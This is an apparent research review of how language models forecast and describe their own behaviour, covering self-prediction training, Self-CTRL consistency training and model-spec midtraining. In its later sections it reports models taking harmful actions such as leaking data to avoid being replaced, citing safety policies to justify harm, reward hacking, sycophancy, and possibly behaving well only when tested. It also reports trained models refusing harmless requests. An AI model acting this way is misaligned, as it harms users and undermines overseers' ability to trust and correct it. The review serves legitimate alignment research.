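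To test whether a change in behaviour could change the forecasts, as well as the reverse, the researchers added training on nonsense questions with arbitrary answers but no forecasts. The model then forecast its behaviour on those questions with 90.5% accuracy, while a model not trained on them did no better than chance.

Guo and colleagues also found some evidence for self-simulation. They copied internal states from one run of the model into another and measured how far each copy shifted the model's answer and its forecast. The two shifts correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the one trained without it, and 0.20 in the original model. The evidence is weaker for the other half of the task, working out the answer without the hint, because changes to that answer coincided with changes to the forecast in only one of the two directions tested.

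One proposed explanation is that a model's forecasts come to follow its present behaviour as long as the training records stay close enough to that behaviour. In experiments that varied the share of records matching the model's current behaviour, the effect appeared at 70% but not at 60%. But a higher learning rate caused more drift and still made the forecasts follow present behaviour more strongly, which this explanation doesn't predict.

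When fine-tuning trains only a small set of added weights, a number called the rank sets their capacity. In Guo and colleagues' tests, forecasts favoured present behaviour only at ranks of 96 or more. In *Would this change your answer?*, Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned at rank 64, which might help explain why it showed no advantage in forecasting itself. But Binder and colleagues found a clear advantage for Llama at rank 32, so rank can't be the whole explanation.

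## Measuring behaviour again after self-prediction training

Blandfort and Pawar trained models to forecast their general tendencies as well as single responses, and then measured the trained models' behaviour again.

Their main study provides a baseline from models without self-prediction training. They divided their nine evaluations into conditions and measured how often each model showed the behaviour in each condition. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an exam subject, and the rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons under pushback. They scored forecasts by their correlation with the measured rates. When the models saw the exact test questions and not just a description of the situation, their average score rose from 0.04 to 0.24. With the same questions, forecasts about "capable AI agents in general" scored 0.28. The average of the other models' measured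 rates, used in place of a forecast, scored 0.53.

So the models' forecasts captured something about how AI assistants behave but little about how each model differs from the others. But when the models had only the description, their forecasts of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower if the question asked about "you" rather than AI agents in general.

### Three kinds of training record

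For the training experiment, Blandfort and Pawar wanted a tendency that differs between models, so that general knowledge about AI would not be enough to forecast it. They used yes-or-no questions in 151 categories, separate from the nine evaluations. For some questions, "yes" is the answer that shows the behaviour being tested, and for others it is "no". If a model gives the answer that shows the behaviour 80% of the time when that answer is "yes", but 50% when it is "no", its acquiescence gap is 0.30. The gap measures how readily the model says yes regardless of content. Models' overall rates of agreement are strongly correlated with one another, but their gaps hardly are.

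The researchers fine-tuned models on three kinds of record.

| Record | What the model sees | What it has to forecast | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates | Several questions of one kind | How many of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes" | 83 |
| Deviations | Several questions of one kind | How many more or fewer times it would say "yes" than a typical model | −17 |
| Single responses | One prompt | A property of its next response, such as the second word | A word |

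The first two never name the category, so the model must infer the kind of question from the examples. In the second, the correct answer is the model's own rate minus the average rate of other models, which makes the whole target specific to the model. The third follows Binder and colleagues' original experiment and uses 30,000 examples.

Blandfort and Pawar write one round of training as

G(M) = finetune(M₀, behaviour(M)).

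The procedure G records a model's behaviour and trains a fresh copy of the original model, M₀, on that record. A model is a fixed point of G if training M₀ on its record would produce the same model again. The researchers applied G once, to M₀, and then measured the resulting model's behaviour.

### Forecasts before and after

The table shows the results of training on rates. All correlations are for 40 categories held out of training, and measurement noise would limit even a perfect forecaster to a correlation of about 0.98. Drift is the size of the change in the model's gap, and the models are listed from least to most drift.

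| Model | Drift | Original model's forecasts, against its own behaviour | Trained model's forecasts, against the original behaviour | Trained model's forecasts, against its present behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.042 | −0.173 | 0.713 | 0.719 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.051 | 0.761 | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.117 | 0.762 | 0.949 | 0.851 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.269 | 0.463 | 0.736 | 0.934 |

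After training, every model forecast its current behaviour better than the original model had forecast its own. Gemma and Qwen were already good at this task before training, with correlations of 0.76, which is surprising given the near-zero scores in the main study. The example questions may have helped, and saying yes too readily is less embarrassing to forecast than misusing a tool.

Qwen's results show most clearly why behaviour should be measured again after training. The correlation between its forecasts and its behaviour rose from 0.76 to 0.95 when measured against records from before training, but only to 0.85 when measured against its behaviour after training. About half of the apparent improvement therefore came from using outdated records.

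DeepSeek has a different problem: it did not learn its record very well. Its forecasts fit its old and new behaviour equally well, but neither closely. Its behaviour also changed the least, so new records would be almost the same as the old ones and could hardly help. More data or longer training might help it more than another round.

Blandfort and Pawar's figures don't support their conclusion that the less a model's behaviour moves, the closer its forecasts get to the training target. DeepSeek moved least but has the lowest correlation with the target, while Qwen moved more than Gemma and has the highest. The figures do support the weaker claim that the less a model's behaviour moves, the smaller the difference between how well its forecasts fit the old behaviour and how well they fit the new. That difference is 0.006 for DeepSeek, 0.007 for Gemma, 0.098 for Qwen and 0.198 for Llama. But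 this pattern is nearly automatic, because forecasts can't fit old and new behaviour differently if the two are the same.

Correlations also fail to detect a forecasting error that is the same in every category. Suppose training had raised Llama's gap by 0.27 in every category while its forecasts still described the old gaps exactly. The forecasts would correlate perfectly with the new behaviour and be wrong by 27 percentage points every time. A developer can use the correlation to check whether the forecasts identify the categories in which the model says yes too readily, but would also need the average error in percentage points to check whether they are right about how often it does so.

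### The figures for Llama

In Blandfort and Pawar's table, the trained Llama's forecasts fit its present behaviour (0.934) better than its original behaviour (0.736). These figures are evidence against their statement that it "partly describes the model it used to be".

The two figures may be swapped. According to a footnote, the researchers measured the trained Llama's behaviour on a subsample of 100 items, which adds noise and lowers the correlation, so the figure for its present behaviour is conservative. That caveat fits 0.736 much better than 0.934, which is already close to the ceiling. Swapping the figures would also make Llama's result resemble that of Qwen, the other model with substantial drift. But this is an inference from the surrounding text, and the error could be in the sentence rather than the table.

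If the table is right, Llama's forecasts tracked its behaviour as it changed, even though its training records didn't describe the new behaviour, as Guo and colleagues found with hints. If the figures are swapped, Llama is the experiment's strongest example of an outdated self-description. Until someone settles this, Llama can't count as evidence for either view.

Llama's forecasts became much better than the original's 0.463, whichever set of behaviour measurements they are compared with. Its behaviour also changed in pattern, not just in level. If the same forecasts correlate at 0.934 with one set of measurements and at 0.736 with another, the correlation between the two sets must lie between 0.45 and 0.93. Some of the difference between the sets will be noise from the smaller sample.

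Only Qwen's forecasts clearly fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Gemma's and DeepSeek's behaviour changed too little to tell whether their forecasts would follow the old behaviour or the new.

### Checking whether behaviour became more typical

A model's self-predictions can improve because its behaviour has become more like that of other models. If it describes a typical AI assistant when asked about itself, and training then makes it more typical, the description becomes more accurate even though the model has learned nothing about itself.

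To check whether training had made the model's behaviour more typical, Blandfort and Pawar used the average behaviour of the other models as a second forecaster. This average uses no information from the model being tested, so if it predicts the trained model better than it predicted the original, the model's behaviour must have become more typical. They subtracted the improvement in the average's score from the improvement in the model's own score and treated the remainder as the gain in self-knowledge.

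The result is for DiscrimEval, one of the nine evaluations. It measures how decisions about loans, jobs or parole vary with the applicant's age, sex and race. The forecasts used only a description, without the test questions. The last column, taken from a separate table in the paper, shows whether the measurements were reliable enough to pass the researchers' noise filter.

| Model and records | Rise in the model's own score | Rise in the score of the other models' average | Remainder | Passed the noise filter |
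|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rates | 0.218 | 0.126 | 0.092 | No |
| Gemma, rates | 0.408 | 0.119 | 0.289 | Yes |
| Qwen, rates | 0.113 | 0.049 | 0.065 | No |
| DeepSeek, rates | 0.040 | −0.095 | 0.135 | Yes |
| Gemma, deviations | 0.635 | 0.232 | 0.403 | Yes |
| Llama, deviations | 0.135 | 0.027 | 0.108 | No |
| DeepSeek, deviations | −0.143 | −0.101 | −0.042 | Yes |

Training on rates made behaviour more typical in three of the four models, and in Llama this accounts for more than half of the apparent gain. After training on single responses, Llama's remainder was about zero, so its whole gain came from more typical behaviour. (Llama's measurements failed the filter after both other kinds of training, so this result calls for the same caution.)

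The remainder is positive for all four models trained on rates, but only Gemma and DeepSeek passed the filter. DeepSeek's remainder has opposite signs for the two kinds of record. Its value of 0.135 also comes mostly from the subtraction, because DeepSeek's own score barely rose while its behaviour became less typical. The evidence for a real gain on DiscrimEval therefore comes largely from Gemma.

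Even Gemma's gain may not reflect self-knowledge. The original Gemma scored 0.00 on this evaluation, so its answers didn't usefully describe even typical behaviour. Training might have taught it how AI models in general make such decisions. That would raise its score even if its own behaviour became no more typical, and the subtraction would not remove the effect. Blandfort and Pawar used a suitable test for this in their main study, scoring each untrained model's answers against the behaviour of other models as well as its own. If the trained Gemma's answers fit other models just as well, it has learned about AI models in general rather than about itself.

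Researchers could divide up the gain more directly by scoring the original and trained models' forecasts against each other's behaviour. Scoring the original model's forecasts against the trained model's behaviour shows how much the change in behaviour contributes by itself, and the reverse shows how much the change in forecasts contributes. This needs no other models, and the researchers would already have the forecasts and behaviour data from both.

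Other evaluations showed no consistent benefit. After training on rates, the correlation between forecast and actual sycophancy rose from 0.06 to 0.29 for DeepSeek but fell from −0.11 to −0.34 for Gemma and from 0.00 to −0.24 for Llama. Averaged over the evaluations, no model trained on rates gained more than 0.04. When the models could see the exact test questions, the results were erratic. On an evaluation of harmful tool use under pressure, Gemma's score rose from 0.12 to 0.72 and Llama's fell from 0.51 to −0.13.

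### Single responses and general tendencies

Training on single responses worked well for predicting single responses. The table compares accuracy on new questions about single responses with the average correlation for general tendencies, which the models forecast from a description. Qwen3-30B replaces the larger Qwen model here.

| Model | Single responses, before and after | Always guessing the most common answer | General tendencies, before and after |
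|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 43.2% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 42.6% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 38.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 38.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Llama became far better at forecasting what it would do with one prompt, but its knowledge of its tendencies hardly changed. When the models could see the exact test questions, two improved slightly and two got worse. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that forecasting behaviour on one prompt and knowing one's tendencies are separate abilities, and that doing well at the first is not evidence of the second.

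The practical warning is sound, since a developer who trains a model to predict single responses and then asks about its general tendencies will get answers no better than before. The evidence for two separate abilities is weaker, because training on rates didn't improve the average score for general tendencies either, even though it trained the kind of forecast that the evaluations require. The obstacle may be the change of subject, from yes-or-no questions to tool misuse and sycophancy, rather than the step from one response to many. A fairer test would be whether models trained on single responses can forecast their acquiescence gaps, where training on rates produced large gains. Blandfort and Pawar propose a similar comparison, testing both sorts of trained model on both sorts of question, but have not run it.

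They offer an explanation, which they label as interpretation. When a model processes a prompt, its internal state already contains information about the response it is about to give. Training only has to connect that information to the forecast, so it works quickly and carries over to new prompts. But a rate over many situations isn't present in the calculation for any one of them. It would appear only if someone ran the model many times. Training can then only make the model memorize a number for each kind of question, which would explain why the gains are narrow.

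One proposed test would give a model all the questions in a condition at once, ask for an overall rate, and compare it with the average of the model's forecasts for the individual questions. If the difficulty is combining many cases, the overall forecast should be worse, even though the information is the same. Another test would have the model write out its response to each question before forecasting, to see whether it can simulate itself but doesn't do so unprompted. The most direct test is to train a simple linear probe to predict a model's rates from its internal states. If the probe succeeds where the model's own answers fail, the internal states contain the information but the model isn't using it to answer.

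Earlier experiments give some reason to think that tendencies are sometimes available in this way. Betley and colleagues, cited in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although nobody had trained them to report on themselves. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reproduced this kind of self-description with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest set of added weights that this kind of fine-tuning allows. Adding one fixed vector to the model's internal state recovered the full effect.

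A tendency that depends on a single vector is present every time the model runs, so the model could use it when forecasting its own behaviour. However, researchers had recently trained these tendencies in, and they covered one narrow kind of choice. How often an ordinary model gives in to users probably depends on many things at once, such as the subject and how sure the model is of its answer. The vectors in the 2025 paper were also specific to one domain, which is consistent with the narrow gains that Blandfort and Pawar found. Whether a model can learn to report a tendency may therefore depend on how simply its weights produce that tendency, as well as on how many situations the tendency covers.

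### Why one round is not enough

Blandfort and Pawar write that Gemma nearly reached a fixed point in one round. Its behaviour moved by only 0.051, so a second set of records would look much like the first. But convergence depends on whether each change is smaller than the last, and one round gives only one change.

Suppose that any change in the recorded gap changes the gap of the model trained on it by b times as much. Llama's first-round drift of 0.269 is compatible with any value of b. The table shows how Llama's gap would change in later rounds for three assumed values of b.

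| Assumed b | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.269 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.269 | 0.188 | 0.132 |
| −1.2 | 0.269 | −0.323 | 0.387 |

With b = 0, the drift is a side effect of fine-tuning that doesn't depend on the numbers in the records. Because G always starts again from M₀, the same side effect occurs in each round and doesn't build up. The second set of records already includes it, so the forecasts are up to date after two rounds. With b = 0.7, the process also converges, but the changes add up to 0.90, and the final model would behave very differently from the original. With b = −1.2, the process never converges.

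The same uncertainty applies to Gemma. If b were 0.7, its total drift would be 0.17, more than three times the first change. A second round would give a first estimate of b, using the method for measuring feedback from two rounds. Further rounds would show whether the estimate holds and whether the forecasts come to fit present behaviour as well as they fit the records. Starting from two different sets of records would show whether both lead to the same model. Checking how typical and how varied the behaviour is in each round would also be useful, since a process can converge because the model has become uniform.

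Guo and colleagues came close to a second round when they trained a fresh copy of the original model on their tuned model's records, as G requires. The new model's forecasts fit its own behaviour better than they fit the behaviour in those records. Its behaviour must therefore have changed again, so it had not settled after one round. But Guo and colleagues penalized changes in behaviour, so the second change may differ in size under Blandfort and Pawar's training, which had no such penalty.

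### Updating the records during training

Researchers can update the records during training instead of waiting for the end of a round. Guo and colleagues updated them at every step when testing how closely the records must match present behaviour. When enough of the records were correct, the trained models' forecasts followed their present behaviour. However, these models gave the same answers as the original, both with and without the hint, on only about half of the questions. With fixed records of the original's behaviour, this agreement stabilized at about 86%. Both set-ups penalized models for moving away from the original.

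Training on fixed records may have kept the model's behaviour close to the original's. If forecast and behaviour share much of their calculation, training the forecast towards the original model's answers also moves the behaviour towards them. Fresh records describe whatever the model does now, so training on them does not have this effect. Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, updating the records keeps the self-description current, but the model it describes no longer behaves like the original.

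In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to report on their own internal states. Many recent models contain layers made up of separate subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The training questions included which expert the router at layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". The program read the correct answer from the same run of the network that produced the report, so the answer was never out of date.

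Geiping argues that training on old records would teach the model to guess from the text. If the router now picks a different expert, the recorded one no longer appears anywhere in the model's calculation, so the model has no other way to predict it. To further discourage guessing, Geiping gave less weight to examples whose answer was the usual expert for that word.

For most kinds of question, the correct answers changed considerably during training, so records from the original model would have been out of date. Where an answer had changed, the trained model mostly gave the new one. However, when two experts were almost tied, tiny rounding differences between two ways of running the model could change which one came first. The model still named one of the two, but its choice between them was no better than a guess.

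This is good evidence that training with current records can keep self-reports current while the model changes. But it concerns states that exist within a single run, so it is closer to forecasting a single response than to knowing a tendency. Linear probes read the models' internal states about as well before training as after it, so the states don't appear to have become easier to read, although the simplification seen in the small networks might suggest they would.

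The main obstacle to doing the same for tendencies is the computation required. Geiping's program gets each correct answer from a calculation it has to run anyway, but measuring a rate takes many responses, and the measurement is out of date again after enough training steps. *Would this change your answer?* therefore favours keeping behaviour constant. Its penalty on changes in ordinary behaviour applied to only 1% of the training examples, and it also preserved the model's ability to reason at length, which self-prediction training otherwise damaged. With such a penalty, a developer could leave self-prediction until all other training is finished and use one set of records throughout. The developer would still have to rerun the trained model to check whether the penalty had worked, because behaviour drifted in Guo and colleagues' experiments despite a penalty.

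## Training descriptions and behaviour to agree

A developer can also reward a model whenever its description of itself agrees with its behaviour, and let training change either one. The developer may want to change the behaviour, because models often describe themselves as more careful than they are. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models for their rules on 45 kinds of harmful request and then sent them such requests. Llama-3.3-70B claimed to refuse without exception in 80% of the categories, but on average only about a quarter of its responses fitted its rules. It refused 56% of the requests in their original wording and 19% of reworded versions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest for following its own rules, at 80%, but that score excludes the 29% of categories where its rules were too vague to test.

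### Two gradients and a weight

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained a model on the agreement itself. They ask the model two questions in separate conversations. One is an ordinary request x, to which the model gives a response y. The other, x_d, asks how the model handles requests of that kind, and the answer is a description d. A consistency function φ(d, y) is high when the description fits the response. The loss is

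L = −E[φ(d, y)],

where the model samples d and y independently. Its gradient has two parts:

∇L = −E[(∇log p(y | x) + ∇log p(d | x_d)) φ(d, y)].

The first part makes responses that fit the descriptions more likely, and the second makes descriptions that fit the responses more likely. Pres and colleagues separate them into two losses and weight them:

L = λ L_behaviour + (1 − λ) L_description.

With λ = 0, training treats the responses as fixed data, as a stop-gradient would, and rewards only better descriptions. With λ = 1, it rewards only responses that better fit the descriptions. The experiments also included λ = 0.5.

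A toy case shows what λ does. Suppose a model claims with probability r that it would refuse a certain request, and refuses it with probability q. Claim and response agree with probability

A = rq + (1 − r)(1 − q).

Raising r changes the agreement rate A at the rate 2q − 1, and raising q changes it at the rate 2r − 1. If a model says it would refuse with probability r = 0.9 but refuses with probability q = 0.2, its description and behaviour agree only 26% of the time. Training only the description lowers r to 0, so the model always says it would comply, which is right 80% of the time. Training only the behaviour raises q to 1, so the model always refuses. If training adjusts both probabilities directly, any λ above 0.36 produces a model that always refuses and says so, while any λ between 0 and 0.36 produces one that always complies and says so. Agreement is perfect in both cases, so a developer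 can't use the reward to decide which of these models is better.

### One update

In the experiment on refusals, each update takes a request and the matching question about how the model handles such requests.

1. The model samples eight responses and eight descriptions.
2. The program picks a reference response and a reference description, in each case the one to which the model gives the highest probability.
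3. It scores each description against the reference response, and each response against the reference description.
4. It compares each score with the average of its group of eight.
5. One gradient step makes the above-average candidates more likely and the below-average ones less likely, with weight λ for responses and 1 − λ for descriptions.

If all eight descriptions get the same score, the model learns nothing from that step about how to describe itself. When a model refuses a request 60% of the time, its descriptions are always scored against a refusal, so the reference leaves out the less likely answers, as records made at temperature 0 do. Pres and colleagues mention that scoring all pairs of candidates would better capture the range of behaviour. They also expect the method to miss rare behaviours, because training can only reward descriptions of behaviour that was sampled.

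### Coins with a hidden bias

In the first experiment, which can be scored exactly, Pres and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. The model writes a string of heads and tails when asked to flip a coin 100 times, and a short program that specifies the probability of heads when asked to describe the coin.

| Coins | Number | Example flips | True bias stated in training | Consistency training |
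|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supervised | 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Experimental | 40 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Held out | 10 | Yes | No | No |

For the 40 experimental coins, the researchers then trained only the descriptions (λ = 0). If the model states a bias of p and its own flips contain h heads and t tails, the score is

φ = [h ln p + t ln(1 − p)]/(h + t).

This is the logarithmic score, so the description that scores best states the share of heads in the model's own flips. The program never uses the true bias of these coins. The researchers also saved samples from before this stage and penalized the model for making them less likely, to keep the flips from drifting.

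They measured success by

R² = 1 − Σ(p̂ − p)²/Σ(p − p̄)²,

where p̂ is the stated bias, p is the share of heads the model actually produces, and p̄ is the average of p over the coins. An R² of 1 means that every stated bias is exact, and 0 is what the model would get by stating the average for every coin. On the held-out coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. Since their biases are evenly spaced, this corresponds to a typical error of roughly 15 percentage points, down from 22.

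A comparison model that had been told the true biases of all 90 other coins reached 0.62 on the held-out coins. Checking descriptions against the model's own flips therefore worked about as well as supplying the right answers, though with only ten coins and one training run, this could be due to chance. The descriptions also fitted the true biases about as well as they fitted the model's own flips (0.63 against 0.64). If training had made the coins much more lopsided to suit the descriptions, these two figures should have differed more. The model therefore seems to have gained real self-knowledge, while its behaviour stayed much the same.

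Training the flips on the same score would probably have pushed the model towards all heads. For a stated bias of 0.7, a string with 70% heads scores −0.61, but an all-heads string scores higher, at −0.36. Once the model produced only heads, the best description would have been a bias of 1.

### Rules about refusing requests

The second experiment has no exact score. Pres and colleagues took requests from SpecEval, a collection for testing whether models follow written principles, and sorted them into ten categories such as privacy, hate speech and human control over AI. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 756 requests from eight of the categories. Each description was a two- or three-sentence rule about what the model would and wouldn't write.

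Such a model can agree with itself without becoming more honest or better behaved. It could refuse every request and say that it does, much as models trained on self-agreement learned to give the same answer to every problem. It could also adopt a rule so vague that any response fits. In early versions, the models often ended up with the principle "be safe" in every category. They may have followed it as they understood safety, but nobody could use it to predict which requests they would refuse.

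Pres and colleagues used several defences against these solutions:

- **Structured questions.** They merged overlapping principles into broad categories and asked for concrete criteria: what the model will not write, what it will write, and under what conditions.
- **A jury.** Llama itself judged whether each response followed the rule, under eight different sets of instructions. Four favoured a moral theory, such as utilitarianism or care ethics, and four rejected one. A vague rule should divide such a jury and so lower its average score.
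- **An engagement reward.** When training behaviour, they added 0.4 times the score of another judge, which penalized refusals that the model's rule did not require.
- **Ordinary training data.** Whenever behaviour was being trained, they kept training on normal instructions and answers as well.
- **An anchor to the old model.** When training only one side, they penalized changes to the other by keeping samples of the original model's output likely.

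The engagement reward alone doesn't rule out the first trivial solution. Its judge accepts any refusal that the rule requires, so a model with the rule "I refuse everything" would pass. The structured question and the ordinary training data have to rule out that solution.

At first the researchers wanted each juror to estimate how likely a response was under the rule, as in the coin experiment. But the estimates varied too little between responses to guide training, and the jurors tended to judge whether a response was good instead of whether it fitted the rule. The small model's judgements were also noisy. So the researchers asked only whether the response complied with the rule, which they call their biggest limitation. A response can comply with a rule even if nobody could have predicted it from that rule. For example, a refusal hardly ever breaks a rule about what not to write, and nearly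 every ordinary response complies with a rule that forbids only extreme things.

### Better descriptions or narrower ones

The table shows the results for Llama. HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests, and a failure means the model complied. For the next column, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read each description and wrote new requests that the model should refuse if the description was right. The last column uses 300 harmless user requests.

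| What was trained | HarmBench failures | Refused when its rule required it | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.0% | 36% | 1% or 3% (the paper gives both) |
| Descriptions (λ = 0) | Somewhat lower | 92% | 3% |
| Both (λ = 0.5) | 3.5% | 91% | 7% |
| Behaviour (λ = 1) | 0.5% | 62% | 10% |

Each kind of training mainly improved what it targeted, and training both gave most of both benefits. The model trained on behaviour became safer but refused one harmless request in ten. Training only the descriptions also slightly reduced HarmBench failures despite the anchor, so setting λ = 0 did not completely prevent the behaviour from changing.

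The rise from 36% to 92% overstates the improvement. The researchers chose their training settings partly on a smaller version of this test. More importantly, the descriptions changed in ways that made the test easier to pass. In one example, a user asked the model to read applicants' personal statements and flag minority candidates who might struggle with a university's traditional values. The original model had a rule against promoting discrimination but offered to do the analysis anyway. After description training, it still asked for the statements, but its rule for hate speech now prohibited only instructions for suicide, recipes for explosives and the home addresses of public figures. The jury's score rose from 0 to 1. In another example, the model wrote a policy that gave an AI assistant final control over a company's projects. Its new rule for requests about human control of AI prohibited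 help with hacking credit card systems, and the jury again approved unanimously, although it had been instructed to reject irrelevant rules.

The new rules are more accurate than the old ones, because the model no longer claims a restriction that it ignores. But a rule that lists extreme harms leads Gemini to write requests that almost any assistant would refuse. For privacy, Gemini wrote a request asking how to get a stranger's Social Security number. The 92% shows that the model keeps to its narrower rules, but it is little evidence of how the model treats requests that those rules don't mention.

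A second test covers such requests. Gemini wrote 400 borderline requests and predicted whether the model would refuse each one, once with the model's description and once without. Pres and colleagues report the gain from reading the description as a share of the largest possible gain,

(accuracy with − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without).

Training the descriptions raised this score from −0.09 to 0.81, and training both sides raised it to 0.66. Given the accuracies without a description, the first two figures imply that Gemini predicted about 71% of the original model's responses correctly after reading its descriptions, and about 95% after description training. This is the best evidence that the descriptions became more useful, but it would be stronger with a comparison against always predicting "comply". If the model complies with nearly all borderline requests, a narrow rule may help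 Gemini only by making it guess compliance more often.

The same method did much less for Qwen3-8B. The jury was close to unanimous before training began, and because the model already complied with nearly every training request, a vague rule scored as well as a specific one. Pres and colleagues conclude that the training requests must include enough cases on both sides of a rule.

### Whether consistency made the model predictable

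If agreement with a self-description made behaviour simpler, an outsider should predict that behaviour better even without reading the description. Pres and colleagues report how accurately Gemini predicted behaviour on the borderline requests without the description.

| What was trained | Gemini's accuracy without a description |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% |
| Descriptions (λ = 0) | 73.2% |
| Behaviour, to fit the model's descriptions (λ = 1) | 78.5% |
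| Behaviour, judged without any description | 81.5% |

Behaviour training made the model easier to predict, but the baseline in the last row made it at least as predictable without using self-descriptions. The baseline used the same requests and training procedure, but the judge assessed only whether the model would endorse the response. The difference between 78.5% and 81.5% could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of about two points. Even so, the results are not evidence that self-consistency made the model more predictable.

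The researchers' explanation is that Llama's original rules were vague, so fitting behaviour to them pushed the model towards the way a typical safe assistant behaves, which Gemini can guess without the description. This also explains why the gain from reading the description oddly fell to −0.29 after behaviour training. Gemini's accuracy with the description stayed at about 72%, but its accuracy without one rose. Blandfort and Pawar found the same kind of change when self-prediction training made some models more typical.

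Description training did not change how accurately Gemini predicted the model's behaviour, so the descriptions seem to have improved without the behaviour becoming easier to predict. The small networks, by contrast, became simpler when they learned to predict themselves, though here the anchor discouraged any change in behaviour. The test could detect only shifts towards what Gemini already predicted, because Gemini, unlike the second model in cross-prediction, had no records of the model's responses.

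### Making behaviour follow principles

Before this experiment, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Position* that the two directions would help each other, because better-behaved models should be easier to explain and models that explain themselves well should be easier to control. The results for Llama support this only weakly. Description training slightly reduced harmful responses, but reading the descriptions lowered Gemini's accuracy more after behaviour training than before it.

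The stronger argument for training behaviour is that a model's stated principles are often better than its conduct. In the admissions example, the developer would presumably prefer the model to keep its rule against discrimination and stop offering the analysis. Behaviour training achieved this. Changing only the description to match the behaviour would help an auditor but leave the applicants no better off.

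Developers already train models to match a written description, usually one written by people. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values Anthropic intends its model Claude to have, and state that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Anthropic has found that training on documents about this constitution improves behaviour in situations very unlike those documents, whereas training on demonstrations of good behaviour is often not enough.

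Li, Wichers and colleagues tested this on open-weight models in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). Before the usual fine-tuning on good conversations, they trained the models on synthetic documents that discuss a specification of intended behaviour. In the test, each model managed a company's email, discovered that it might be replaced, and could try to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking data. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%.

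When people write the rules, training can't shrink them to fit the model's behaviour, as happened with Llama's rules, but the model can still reinterpret them. Li and colleagues found that models trained on bare rules sometimes used their own safety policies to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced the rate to 12%, and explaining the reasons behind the rules reduced it to 2%. Self-CTRL's rules gave no reasons, and its jury only checked whether a response complied with them. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to draft a response, criticize it against whatever principles the user or developer supplies, and revise it. This leaves a written record of how the model interpreted each principle.

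Agreement can also preserve bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave open-weight models various faults and then applied seven methods that reward consistency between a model's own outputs or internal states. None of them used self-descriptions the way Self-CTRL does. The methods usually reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. One of them, which trains a model to process a prompt the same way with and without a misleading cue, cut reward hacking by 55 percentage points and raised sycophancy by 19. The models were often sycophantic even without the cue, so training had no better behaviour to copy. As with Gemini's predictions, a simple control accounted for part of the effect. Fine-tuning models on their own most likely answers, with no consistency check, also reduced reward hacking, though it did not increase sycophancy.

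The value of behaviour training therefore depends on the description it starts from, since a model with a bad principle would learn to follow it more reliably. *Position* also raises the concern that strong pressure to be consistent everywhere could lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, recognize when it is being tested, and behave well only then. The paper answers that a model trained to explain itself faithfully might report its deceptive intent, but that depends on the training rewarding true reports. Llama's jury gave full marks to rules that had little to do with the requests, so a judge of that quality would be a poor safeguard against a model trying to mislead it.

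### Behaviour that is hard to describe

Pres and colleagues worry that training behaviour to fit descriptions will discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words. The reward doesn't measure how well a strategy works. If the model can't describe the strategy it uses, its responses will often fail to match its description, and training will favour a cruder strategy that it can describe.

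They found little loss in their own experiment. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within about two points of the original 62%. But they used only 200 questions, so the standard error was more than three points. Recalling facts also involves few strategies that could be lost, and the training was about refusals rather than solving difficult problems.

Work on a related problem suggests that the worry is reasonable. Earlier research found that models trained to give solutions a weaker system can check become less accurate than models trained only to be right. To address this, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose training one model for accuracy and a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easy to check, without changing the answers.

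How much this loss of flexibility matters depends on the task. A refusal policy that nobody can put into words is hard to audit and unfair to users, so a developer may willingly accept less flexibility. In mathematics or programming, where tests can check the result, the developer has much less reason to restrict a model to behaviour it can explain. For such tasks, setting λ = 0 and anchoring the behaviour would be safer, even though the descriptions would then leave out whatever the model can't express.

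## Separating the forecaster from what it forecasts

An anchor like the one in Self-CTRL penalizes changes in behaviour but can't rule them out. A developer who wants a firmer guarantee can give the forecaster its own weights, so that training the forecaster doesn't change the model it forecasts.

### A second model as forecaster

Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained such forecasters for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Each forecaster reads one finished run, including the prompt, reasoning and answer. It forecasts either how often the model would give the same answer again (consistency) or how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt (sensitivity).

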